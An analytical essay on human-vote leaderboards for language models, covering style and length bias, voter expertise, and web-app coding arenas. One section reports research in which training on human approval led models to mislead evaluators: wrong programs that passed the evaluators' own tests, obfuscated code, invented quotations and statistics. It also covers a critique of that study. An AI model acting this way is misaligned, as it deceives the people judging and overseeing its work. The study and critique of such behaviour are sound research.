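The most direct test is to estimate the style coefficients separately for each category. LMArena did this in July 2025 and published the results as a chart. In the accompanying text, it describes the coefficients as fairly stable over time but gives no values and draws no conclusion about the categories. There seems to be no published table of style effects for Arena's hard, coding, math and long-query categories.

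Anyone could estimate style coefficients for each category, because the votes LMArena released with the chart include style counts and category labels. There should be enough votes, at least for length. The 1,096 votes in RSI Arena's second round gave a length coefficient with a margin of about ±0.16, and margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes. The roughly 8,000 battles labeled as math in LMArena's release should therefore give a margin of about ±0.06, enough to distinguish a coefficient of 0.25 from one of 0.10, but not from one of 0.20. The analyst would have to let model strengths differ between categories, since a drop like Llama 3's on hard prompts could otherwise distort the style estimates.

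Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, come closest with actual numbers. They studied 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and estimated formatting effects separately by task. The figures below are changes in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation, and an asterisk marks a 95% interval that excludes zero:

| Task | Battles | Bold | Code blocks |
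|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Math | 1,472 | +16.3% | +10.3% |

Bold text was associated with winning at least as strongly in coding as in writing. It was associated with 28.1% higher odds of winning in coding and 15.1% higher odds in writing, equivalent to moving an even chance of winning to 56% and 53.5% respectively. These results show no sign that people who ask for code are unaffected by formatting. The math estimate is lower than the coding estimate, but it comes from so few battles that it is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

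These comparisons are rough because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted prompts with French keywords, a method they had not validated, and about a third of the prompts ended up in "other". A single list of style features also suits some tasks badly. Code blocks, for example, help an answer win votes in coding but hurt it in writing, so their average effect across all tasks is close to zero. In an answer about code, a code block serves a practical purpose, since it separates the program from the commentary and makes the program easier to copy.

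The French study doesn't break down the effect of length by task, but it found a weaker effect when answers were already long. When the answers were longer than the median, a standard deviation of extra length went with 6.3% higher odds of winning, compared with 44.6% when they were shorter. Part of this gap arises because the study measures length differences in raw tokens, and 200 extra tokens are a much bigger change to a short answer. If hard and coding prompts produce longer answers, length may sway those votes less just because the answers are already long. A weaker effect on those prompts therefore wouldn't mean that voters were checking the content more carefully.

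Zilinskas and colleagues found a much clearer difference between short and long conversations. With all their style measures in the regression, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user had sent one message and by only 3.1% when the user had sent more. The corresponding figures for length, 10.9% and 7.7%, were too close to show a clear difference. Perhaps people who have seen how two models handle a follow-up question rely less on first impressions. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have been more careful from the start.

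*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft based on two of Arena's open datasets, assumes that an answer's value to a voter depends on its style and on the benchmark scores of the model that wrote it. The weights on both can change with the meaning of the prompt. Bold text, tables and lists added most value when people wanted information or practical guidance. Complex language was an advantage in math and coding but usually a drawback in practical guidance.

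Caoui then estimated how much more value users got from the models available in July 2025 than from those of a year earlier. Improvements in what he calls model intelligence accounted for 68% of the gain in math and 71% in coding, while better-liked tone, readability and formatting accounted for the rest. In practical guidance, the stylistic share was 44% to 47%. These shares depend on how much the models improved in each respect as well as on what voters value. If math ability had improved faster than formatting, intelligence would account for a larger share of the gain in math even if voters' preferences had stayed the same. Caoui also infers quality from benchmark scores, so his estimates don't measure whether a particular answer was right.

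Caoui's result and the French one are compatible. Suppose the weaker model's answer has a one-unit advantage in length. If the stronger model leads by 0.2 in log-odds, as it might on an easy prompt, the length advantage of 0.249 slightly outweighs that lead, and the stronger model wins 49% of the time. On a hard prompt where the lead is 1.0, the stronger model wins 68% of the time, compared with 73% if the answers were equally long. The style coefficient is the same in both cases, but style decides fewer votes when the models differ more in ability. A harder category may therefore rank models more reliably even if its voters care just as much about style. This benefit disappears when two models are about equally good, as models at the top of a leaderboard often are.

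Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs an arena inside a chat application for its registered users. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a strong overall effect of length. Before any adjustment for model strength, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI classified its prompts by task and difficulty but didn't publish style coefficients for either. Coding made up only 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning 4.0%, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary conversation.

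Scale AI's report compares votes for the same Claude models with and without extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts, with little difference on easier ones. This suggests that voters notice some improvements in substance when a prompt is hard enough for them to matter. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which ranks models by votes on their code completions, provides more indirect evidence. It found that controlling for completion length and waiting time barely changed its broad tiers of models. As with Arena's leaderboards, ranks can stay stable even when style affects votes quite strongly, if the models have similar styles.

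### Does style control also remove quality?

One objection to all these estimates is that a longer answer is often a better one. LMSYS raised this in its original post, using the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning makes the answer longer and more likely to be correct. If voters prefer the answer because it is correct, the regression still credits part of the win to length, because it doesn't measure correctness, and the model's adjusted score is lower as a result.

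Length is probably harder to separate from quality in the categories that are supposed to be more trustworthy. An extra 300 tokens in a reply to "Hello" are likely to be padding, but in a proof they may be the missing steps. The same length coefficient can therefore reflect good or bad judgment depending on the category, so a large one for math would not establish that math voters are easily impressed, nor would a small one establish that they are careful.

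Scale AI's control for loading time has a similar side effect. Its users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of thought. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. But a thinking model takes longer because it does more work, which appears to help on difficult prompts, so the adjustment may take away some of the credit for that work.

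Style control can also leave much of the effect of length in place. In RSI Arena, AI agents received the votes on models they had trained and had three days to improve the models. The agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the largest gain, cutting its model's deficit against a reference model from 207 points to 35 after style control, while the model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. An answer of 61 tokens is only two or three sentences, so the longer answers presumably contained more useful content. The four style terms also can't be expected to capture the whole effect of so large a change.

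LMSYS conceded the objection. It called the analysis observational, acknowledged that quality might be correlated with length, and said it looked forward to running randomised trials. Arena has since made the adjusted ranking its default view, in May 2025 according to Huang and colleagues, and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without the adjustment.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings, with and without an adjustment for formatting, with seven capability benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The adjusted rankings correlated slightly less with all seven. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the differences was statistically clear, and some rested on only ten models. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching on an adjustment for both length and formatting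 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. GPT-5.3 in first place may look more plausible, but the Epoch comparison can't confirm that the new order is better, because neither model was among those that Zilinskas and colleagues could match to the index.

Two years after LMSYS proposed randomised trials, Zilinskas and colleagues still listed one as a next step. In such a trial, an arena would show the same answer to some voters with headings and bold text and to others without, then compare how often it won. Since the words would be identical, any difference would be due to the formatting. Repeating this for chat, coding and math prompts would show where formatting matters most. Length is harder to test this way because removing half of a proof changes its content as well as its style.

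## Can voters tell which answer is right when the question is hard?

On math prompts with a definite answer, voters pick the correct answer much more often than chance. Researchers have mostly not measured whether voters can still do this on questions near the limit of their own knowledge, and there is a reasonable argument on each side.

### Checkable answers and voters who can't check them

Some answers are easy to check. Someone who asks for the roots of an equation can substitute a proposed root back in, and presumably cares more about whether it is correct than how it is formatted. Correctness should therefore decide most votes on math, and style should have less influence.

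People often ask questions they can't answer themselves. A student who can't do an integral probably won't notice a dropped minus sign in a solution, and so has to judge it by its tidy steps and confident tone. More voters are in this position when the question is harder.

Both arguments can apply to a single prompt. LMArena's November 2025 post *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* includes an example about an infinite tree with two branches below every node, where each node is labeled 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The user asks for the value of p, to ten decimal places, that gives exactly a one-half chance that some endless path down the tree contains at most one 1.

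Let a be the chance that an endless path of zeros starts at a given node. The node itself must be 0, and at least one of its two branches must continue the path, so

a = p(1 − (1 − a)²), which gives a = 2 − 1/p.

For a path with at most one 1, either the top node is 0 and a branch offers another such path, or the top node is 1 and a branch offers a path of zeros. Setting the total chance to one half gives

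1/2 = (3/4)p + (1 − p)(2p − 1)/p²

and p ≈ 0.5306. A voter who gets this far can test two rival answers on a calculator in a minute. Anyone else has two ten-digit decimals and a page of unfamiliar algebra.

Whether voters can tell which answer is right depends largely on whether they already know the answer to their own question or know how to test it. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" in LMArena's 2025 data, and anyone can check the answer to that question.

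Under both arguments, most votes on easy math problems should go to the correct answer, but the predictions differ as problems get harder. If checkability matters most, votes should keep favoring the correct answer, and style coefficients should stay lower than in ordinary chat. If voters' own limits matter most, their accuracy should fall towards 50%, or below it when the wrong answer looks better, and style should gain weight relative to ability.

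Suppose a share k of voters can tell which answer is right, and the rest choose the better-looking one, which is correct with probability q. Then

P(vote for the correct answer) = k + (1 − k)q

In Jung and colleagues' roughly 490 math battles with exactly one correct answer, voters chose that answer 74% of the time. If looks are no guide to correctness, voters who don't check are right half the time (q = 0.5), and the share who do check (k) comes to 48%. But stronger models may well both reason better and write more polished answers. If q is 0.65, k is only 26%. The 74% figure is therefore compatible with most voters not checking anything.

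It is also an average over problems that were mostly easy for the models, since both answers were correct in two-thirds of the battles. This is a problem especially for ranking the best models. As models improve, the battles that separate them are increasingly on problems hard enough for one of them to fail, and many voters probably find those problems hard too.

When both math answers were correct, voters named a winner rather than a tie 56% of the time, compared with 72.5% across all battles and 79% in battles on more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting. Math voters therefore seem to notice when two answers agree. They can do this by comparing the last lines, but that doesn't help them decide which answer is right when the last lines differ.

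People at least say they care about correctness. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset in which annotators explained their choices, words related to correctness appeared in 62.4% of the explanations for science and math, 55.1% for code and 49.4% for general prompts. This supports the idea that people look for different things when a question is technical, but it doesn't show that they can tell which answer is correct. The list of correctness words includes "complete", "informative" and "missing", which an annotator might use simply because one answer was longer.

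### Whose expertise is it?

One possible remedy is to count only votes from people who know the subject. The name of Arena Expert, LMArena's leaderboard for expert prompts, suggests that it does this.

LMArena has a language model, DeepSeek-V3, read each prompt without the answers and judge whether it reflects the reasoning and framing of an expert in its field. LMArena tuned the model's instructions and validated them on a subset of its data. Of all prompts, 5.5% qualify, and most of those (3.8% of all prompts) are also hard by the hardness score. The rest are typically advanced but non-technical. In one, the user describes a railway incident in which a track team said "Clear on Main" while still occupying the main line, and asks what communication problems and biases were involved.

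The occupational categories are 23 fields that LMArena adapted from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' classification of occupations. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns each prompt to none, one or several of them. Software accounts for about 28% of prompts, writing and language for 25%, and the sciences for 17%. Expert prompts are most concentrated in math and the sciences.

Arena infers the expertise behind its expert leaderboard and doesn't verify it. In the launch post, LMArena wrote that expertise is "inferred from the prompt only" and warned that its labels would be less strict and noisier than those from hired human experts. Arena's later descriptions make the leaderboard sound more selective. In December 2025, Arena's *Studying the Frontier* referred to "the hardest prompts from expert users", and a help page updated in March 2026 described the prompts as "created by expert contributors". A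 reader could easily conclude that Arena recruits or vets specialists, but none of the three pages mentions a check on anyone's credentials.

The distinction matters for prompts like another of LMArena's expert examples, which asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how to use it to prove that Nash equilibria exist. A student might ask this and vote on a proof they don't yet understand.

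Information about the voter would help. In an analysis of 583,043 prompts from Scale AI's chat application, Scale Labs took each user's latest job title from their résumé and sorted the titles into 12 professions. A job title is better evidence of what someone knows than the wording of their question, but it is still coarse. Knowing that a voter is a nurse helps a good deal in predicting how well she can judge a dosage, but very little in predicting how well she can judge a tax return.

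### What changes on expert prompts

In its December 2025 post, Arena compared 139 models with scores of at least 1,300 on general and expert prompts, with style control applied. It subtracted each model's general score from its expert score and called the difference the model's expert advantage. Of the 139 models, 42 were thinking models.

The median expert advantage was +15 for thinking models and −9 for the others, a gap of 24 points. That would turn an even match into one that the thinking model wins about 53% of the time. The gap is in the direction one would expect if voters notice better reasoning, but it is small, and the individual models vary widely:

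| Model | Expert advantage |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, non-thinking | +85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | +57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | +52 |
| o1-preview, thinking | −11 |
| Grok 4.1 | −25 |
| GPT-4o versions | −29 to −39 |

A non-thinking model gained the most, more than its own thinking version. Google had one of the widest gaps between thinking and non-thinking models (+16 against −29), but its non-thinking group included the open Gemma models, which scored between −33 and −70. Some of the 24 points may therefore come from comparing newer, larger models with older, smaller ones, rather than from reasoning.

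Filtering by prompt can change a comparison substantially. Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 had nearly equal general scores, 1,460 and 1,465, but on expert prompts Opus scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440. That 105-point lead corresponds to winning about 65% of battles. Arena attributed such differences to experts' higher standards, but it hasn't established that the voters are experts. Harder questions could separate the two models even if the voters were the same sort of people as elsewhere on the site.

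LMArena had already reported at launch that expert prompts spread the scores out. Smaller samples give noisier scores, which can make the spread look wider, so LMArena drew random samples from the overall and hard-prompt data with as many votes as the expert data had. Among the top 30 models, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 56 points overall, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. At those gaps, the top model should beat the bottom one about 58% of the time overall and 62% on expert prompts.

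This is decent evidence that people voting on expert prompts aren't just guessing. Suppose model X solves 80% of a set of problems and model Y solves 60%, with their successes independent. X alone is right in 32% of battles, Y alone in 12%, and voters pick at random in the remaining 56%. If voters always recognise a lone correct answer, X wins 60% of battles and leads by about 70 rating points. If they recognise it three-quarters of the time, X wins 55% and its lead halves to 35 points, and if they can only guess, X has no lead.

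The spread can also be wide when votes don't depend on correctness at all. If voters ignore correctness and prefer X's layout 65% of the time, X leads by 108 points, more than it would if voters judged perfectly. Style control should remove much of this lead if its features capture what voters like, but it has no feature for sounding authoritative. The spread will also widen if the models differ more in ability on harder problems, even if voters are no more accurate. Spread therefore measures how consistently votes separate the models, but it doesn't show whether they separate them by correctness.

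LMArena made one outside comparison, between its expert leaderboard and GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks that uses expert annotations. Five models appear in both rankings. Using the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, the rankings disagree only on the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were 4 points apart on the expert leaderboard, well within the margins of error. This is encouraging, but five models is very few. LMArena also made the comparison only for the expert ranking, so it doesn't show that the expert filter improved the match.

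### Judges tested against known answers

Experiments with an answer key address this question more directly. The best known is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual two-stage training with a reward model, makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

They hired 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or students, for questions about a long passage, and 10 students with experience of Python for programming problems. The readers saw the passage, two possible answers, and one model's choice with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged a model's outputs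 from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which:

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, a reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

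Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

The figures from before the training are more useful here. Experienced programmers who could run the code and had a bonus for accuracy misjudged 31% of the programs. The readers did worse, but they had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), which few people can read that quickly. Their error rate probably reflects the time limit more than their ability. Arena voters have no time limit, but they also have no bonus, and Wen and colleagues suggest that they may spend as little as a minute. Unlike the study's participants, arena voters compare two answers, which may make an error easier to find when the other answer is correct.

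The programmers' methods help explain their mistakes. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark (0.59) than with whether it was actually correct (0.49). Running code helped, but they mostly tried cases that a wrong program was likely to get right. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. The code also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. On the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible quotations and statistics.

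The claim about training has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories off after about 480 tokens during training. GPT-4o estimated that this left 86% to 88% of the examples without the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right. Under these conditions the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the main thing it could learn was how to sound right.

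Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting whose reward model came from general human preferences, using full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human judging. In the programming setting, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off and that answers were limited to 384 tokens, which may be why the code became so dense.

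The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in real products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators, and arena votes also come from users. The criticism applies less to the human error rates from before RLHF, because a programmer who accepts a faulty program has made a mistake however the model was trained.

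Even simple math can be hard to judge if the solution is badly written. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found that, on grade-school problems, a model's performance was in tension with how easily human judges could follow its solutions. A clear layout can therefore help a voter tell which answer is right.

Later results come from small samples and use different measures, but they are in the same range as the 74% for math. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators who had the relevant background material compared pairs of conversations. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. On the other 57, they agreed with an automated correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% interval 59% to 82%). In *Search Arena* (2025), experts and users agreed on 68% of untied votes, though agreeing with an expert's preference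 doesn't make a vote correct. None of these results shows how accuracy changes with difficulty.

Language models supplied the reference in two of these comparisons, including the math one, which adds some doubt. Arena reported in September 2026 that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. There is less room for this bias in marking a math answer than in choosing the better essay, but a human answer key would be better.

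### Claims that nobody looks up

Voters could in principle check the answers to factual questions, but most probably don't. When Arena introduced its factuality leaderboard, it acknowledged that checking claims by hand is slow and that votes may not always reflect factuality. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* raises the concern that people will choose an answer full of false information because of how it is presented.

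For the new leaderboard, Arena split the answers in about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles into claims and kept those verifiable on the web. Automated search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true. In text battles, answers contained five such claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would contain at least one false claim about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and one with ten claims about three-quarters of the time. Errors surely cluster, so these figures are rough. Still, as Arena pointed out, a longer answer can look more comprehensive and win the vote while giving the model more chances to be wrong.

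Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, and called the two "largely orthogonal". This is fairly strong evidence that a model that wins votes isn't necessarily a reliable source of facts. The correlation doesn't show how often voters chose the less accurate answer, because Arena compared models' overall scores rather than individual answers. A model can also score well on factuality by saying very little, which voters reasonably dislike. Arena therefore gives factuality a default weight of 25% and votes the other 75%.

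The accuracy of the claims varied somewhat by field, with models largely factual on math and least factual on legal and government questions. The math result covers only claims that one can look up, such as the statement of a theorem, and presumably leaves out most of the working in a user's own problem. In law, a voter who can't check an answer is more likely to see a false claim, and the legal leaderboard counts that vote whether or not the voter has legal training.

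## What do voters reward when they can use the web page a model built?

On a general arena, a coding answer is text, usually a block of code with an explanation, and a voter has to run the code elsewhere or trust that it works. A web development arena runs the code and shows the voter two finished pages to click through. Someone who can't read JavaScript can still tell that a button does nothing, so judging whether a program works this way takes much less expertise than checking a proof. But voters also see how each page looks, and may choose on that instead.

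### WebDev Arena, from prompt to vote

WebDev Arena opened in December 2024. According to Arena, a battle there had four steps:

1. A user typed a request, such as "Build a simple chess game".
2. Two anonymous models each wrote a web app.
3. The site ran each app in its own sandbox, a small virtual machine isolated from everything else, and displayed the two side by side.
4. The user tried both apps and voted for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad".

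Arena asked for good design in every battle, even when the user only wanted a calculator. Along with the user's request, it gave each model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. In it, Arena told the model that it was "an expert frontend React engineer who is also a great UI/UX designer" and promised a $1 million tip for good work. (React is a popular library for building web interfaces.) The model had to write in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, style the page with a toolkit called Tailwind, keep to a consistent colour palette, space the components nicely and put all the code in one file.

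The site's fixed technology could override the user's instructions. In *WebDev Arena*, Willison began a request with "No React, just HTML + CSS + JavaScript", but both models built React apps anyway. He concluded that the site was really a benchmark for React, TypeScript and Tailwind. His vote couldn't reward a model for following that instruction, because neither had followed it.

Arena sorted the prompts into 11 broad topics. The largest were website design (15.3%), games (12.1%) and clones of existing products (11.6%). It also found that a large share of the votes came from sample prompts on the site's front page. Removing duplicates cut the data by 40%, from 103,096 votes to 61,473, but hardly changed the ranking. The sample prompts still weaken one reason for trusting these votes, which is that people test what they need, because a visitor who clicks on a ready-made chess prompt probably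 doesn't need a chess game.

Voters on WebDev Arena declared a tie in 26% of battles, compared with 35% on Chatbot Arena. Since 18% of all votes were "both bad", only about 8% were for two apps that seemed equally good. When voters didn't choose "both bad", they picked a winner about 90% of the time. They also often agreed with each other. In the early leaderboard that Willison reproduced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the runner-up by 196 points, enough to win 76% of their battles.

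Arena took the low share of ties as a sign that web apps are easier to tell apart than chat answers. That seems right, but voters may not have been judging by how well the apps worked. Two working apps still differ in colour and layout, so a voter nearly always has a reason to prefer one.

The "both bad" votes are better evidence that voters care whether an app works. Arena examined these votes and found apps that used nonexistent libraries or contained code that wouldn't compile. Llama 3.1 was the main source. The site showed voters these apps along with their errors, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* also notes. A model that often produces a blank screen will presumably lose to one that doesn't, however good its designs are when they run, but a blank screen is also the easiest fault to notice.

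### How Code Arena replaced it

In WebDev Arena, a model wrote its app in one pass. Code Arena opened on 12 November 2025, according to TestingCatalog. It gives models tools to create, read and edit files and run commands, so they can revise their work before anyone votes. The page appears while the model is still working, and voters can use a live preview or read the source code.

Arena describes three standards for an app: functionality (whether it does what it should), usability (whether it is clear and responsive), and fidelity (whether it matches the request). Voters also assess "design, taste, and aesthetics". Arena wrote that it scores each model on the three standards, but its published leaderboard gives each model a single score. If a model gains 30 points, readers can't tell from the leaderboard whether its apps broke less often or looked better.

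Arena did not carry over any votes from the old site, arguing that merging them would mix judgments made under different scoring systems and conditions. It kept the old leaderboard online for a time as "WebDev Legacy". LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) still linked to it on 16 December, but the link was gone by 9 January 2026 (LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard*, 2026). The new leaderboard had 66,698 votes on 31 models in December, and Arena (2026) counted 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June. A score of 1,200 on the old site is not comparable to a score of 1,200 on the new one, because the models faced different rivals and did a different task.

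Starting again was sensible because even small changes to the set-up can change scores a lot. In WebDev Arena, models normally had to return their app in a fixed format, with separate fields for the title, the extra libraries and the code. When Arena let the same models answer without this format, their scores rose by 13 to 89 points. An 89-point gain raises a model's win rate against a previously equal opponent from half to five in eight. The score therefore measures the model together with the software around it. In 2026 Arena added two OpenAI models to Code Arena under the label "codex-harness", presumably because they run inside OpenAI's own coding software.

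Arena's menus list web development separately from text, but Epoch AI describes the former WebDev Arena as "now a subset of Text Arena" and takes its data from the text coding leaderboard. The text coding category is a filter on chat battles, so its scores don't measure how well a model builds web pages.

The requests have changed as well. Arena analysed more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts from five months and found that games and simulations are falling as a share of the total, while company websites, dashboards and consumer apps are growing. The most common of its seven overlapping categories, at about 29%, is reference-based design, in which the user asks for something modelled on a known product or interface. One user wanted a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows, a start menu and a clock. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for full-stack development, which normally includes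 the server and the database behind a page, neither of which a visitor can see.

### BigCodeArena and the case for running code

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, October 2025) extends the same idea beyond web pages. Its arena runs code in ten languages, including Python and Rust, and in eight environments. The output can be a web page, a game, a data dashboard, a diagram or plain text, and voters can edit the code and run it again.

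The site displays the two results only when both models have finished writing and both programs have finished running, so voters can't see which model was faster. Zhuo and colleagues did this because they expected voters to favour the faster model even when its program was worse. They didn't measure this effect, and its direction isn't obvious, since Scale AI's users preferred chat answers that took longer to load.

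Code Arena, by contrast, lets voters watch the models build the apps. Arena records the waiting time with each vote and says it measures and corrects for the effects of interface changes on voting, but it gives no estimate of how speed affects votes. Arena listed its May 2026 corrections for other voting biases under text, vision, search and documents, but not under code.

In five months, BigCodeArena collected only 14,123 conversations, covering ten models and coming from just over 500 IP addresses. Zhuo and colleagues dropped conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code ran, leaving 4,731 votes. Web design made up 36% of the prompts, problem solving 23% and games 16%. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet close behind.

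The voters were also unusual because, besides the public, they included 15 volunteers, 12 of whom had at least three years' Python experience. The organisers required these volunteers to hold conversations of at least two exchanges. The filter later kept only conversations of that length, so volunteers probably cast a larger share of the 4,731 remaining votes than of the original votes. The paper credits 15 of its co-authors with annotating data, and they are presumably the volunteers.

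BigCodeArena provides a rare record of how much people test. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with a running interface, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Sessions with React apps averaged about 6 clicks and 12 key presses. This is enough to discover that the main button doesn't work, but usually not enough to find subtle problems.

For example, one Code Arena user asked for a chess game that highlights legal moves and detects checkmate. A voter sees the highlighting on the first click, but has to reach checkmate to test whether the game detects it. The fastest checkmate takes two moves by each side, or eight clicks at two clicks per move. That is more clicks than in the average React session, and the voter has to know which moves to play. Most people would probably move a pawn or two and then vote on how the board looks.

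#### Does running the code make votes more reliable?

Zhuo and colleagues claim "more reliable human preferences" in their paper's subtitle. They could have tested this by giving some voters the running programs and others only the code, then comparing both groups' votes with an independent check of which program was correct, but they didn't.

The main evidence comes from AI judges asked to predict the human votes. On web design prompts, seven commercial models predicted the votes more accurately when they also received the results of running the code, with gains of 2.5 to 7.3 percentage points. But the voters had seen those results too, so a judge with the same information should match them better even if they voted entirely on looks. Programmers who re-examined a sample mostly agreed with the original votes, which suggests that the votes are repeatable. However, they also ran the code,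 so their agreement can't show that running it made the votes more repeatable.

The rankings don't settle the question either. BigCodeArena's rank correlation was 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding category, where most voters presumably just read the code, and 0.50 with WebDev Arena. If running code changed people's votes substantially, the correlation with WebDev Arena should be the higher of the two. The mix of tasks may explain why it wasn't, because it rose to 0.68 when Zhuo and colleagues counted only BigCodeArena's plain web pages. These figures are also based on ten models at most. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the difference between 0.50 and 0.68 means very little.

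Seeing a program crash probably still helps people vote against it. This effect is plausible for faults that show up within half a minute, but there is no evidence of it for other faults.

### The same models on text coding and on web pages

Two sets of scores from 2026, three weeks apart, allow a rough comparison between votes on coding in chat and votes on web pages. Arena (2026) published the text coding scores on 14 May, and Arena published the web development scores on 5 June:

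| Model | Text coding | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | 1,563 | 1,567 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,517 | 1,466 |
| Claude's lead | 46 | 101 |

Each leaderboard has its own scale, so only the gaps between models' scores can be compared across them. Claude's lead over Xiaomi's MiMo implies that it would win 57% of their battles on text coding and 64% on web pages. First place alone doesn't show this difference, because Claude had the highest score on both of Arena's lists of the best models at each price.

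Claude's lead over MiMo differs by 55 points between the two leaderboards, and the three weeks between their dates probably don't explain this. Three models priced high enough to compare with Claude and MiMo appear on both Arena's 5 June and 19 June web development lists, and their scores moved by 5, 7 and 23 points in those two weeks.

The wider lead could come from the narrower task, from the tools that models have in Code Arena, or from voters seeing the result. We can't tell which from the scores alone, as with any comparison between a filtered category and a separate arena, so they aren't evidence that Claude's pages worked better or that they only looked better.

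A model can lead in answering questions about software without leading in building it. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first for text prompts about software and IT, by a single point (Arena, 2026). On the same day, it was outside the top four in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers sessions in which AI agents carry out coding work. Claude Fable 5.2 led that index by 107 points but was only eighth in that day's overall text ranking (Arena, 2026). Arena ranks agents partly by users' behaviour, such as whether they download the files or ask for another attempt, so this contrast reflects a change of measure as well as a change of task.

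### When appearance is part of the request

The features that style control measures in chat answers don't capture what makes a web page attractive, such as its colours, spacing and animation. It is also less clear that a leaderboard should remove the effect of appearance. Someone who asks for a bakery's home page wants it to look good, and the user who wanted a Windows 95 desktop would rightly reject one that didn't resemble Windows 95. In such cases, preferring the better-looking page is a judgment of quality. For a booking system or a loan calculator, appearance matters less than whether the dates and sums are right.

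People often want a page that both works and looks good. Zhuo and colleagues describe a user who asked for an event planner, then tested the form by choosing a date and a time, adding a video link and typing in a placeholder name. The user turned to the design in the next message, calling the interface "very boring looking" and asking for more emojis, fun graphics and exciting colours. This is a single case, which the researchers chose to illustrate how people test.

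The difficulty is that a single vote combines the two, and a voter sees all of a page's design but only some of its functions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an app has 20 functions, one of which is broken, and that a voter tries six at random. The voter finds the fault 30% of the time and then votes for the rival app, which is plainer but works. The other 70% of voters see no fault in either app, and three-quarters of them choose the more handsome one. The broken app then gets

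0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53

of the votes and wins. If the fault were a crash on opening, everyone would notice it and the app would lose. If nobody could notice the fault, the app would win 75% of the votes. Appearance therefore does most harm where the faults are hardest to find.

Voters can't see most security faults by using a page. A sign-up page that stores passwords without protection looks and behaves exactly like one that encrypts them. Using the page also doesn't reveal poor maintainability, meaning code that is hard for the next programmer to change. WebDev Arena couldn't have tested much of that anyway, because every app had to fit in one file, a limitation that Arena acknowledged. In Code Arena, voters can open and read the files, but this helps only those who know what to look for and take the time.

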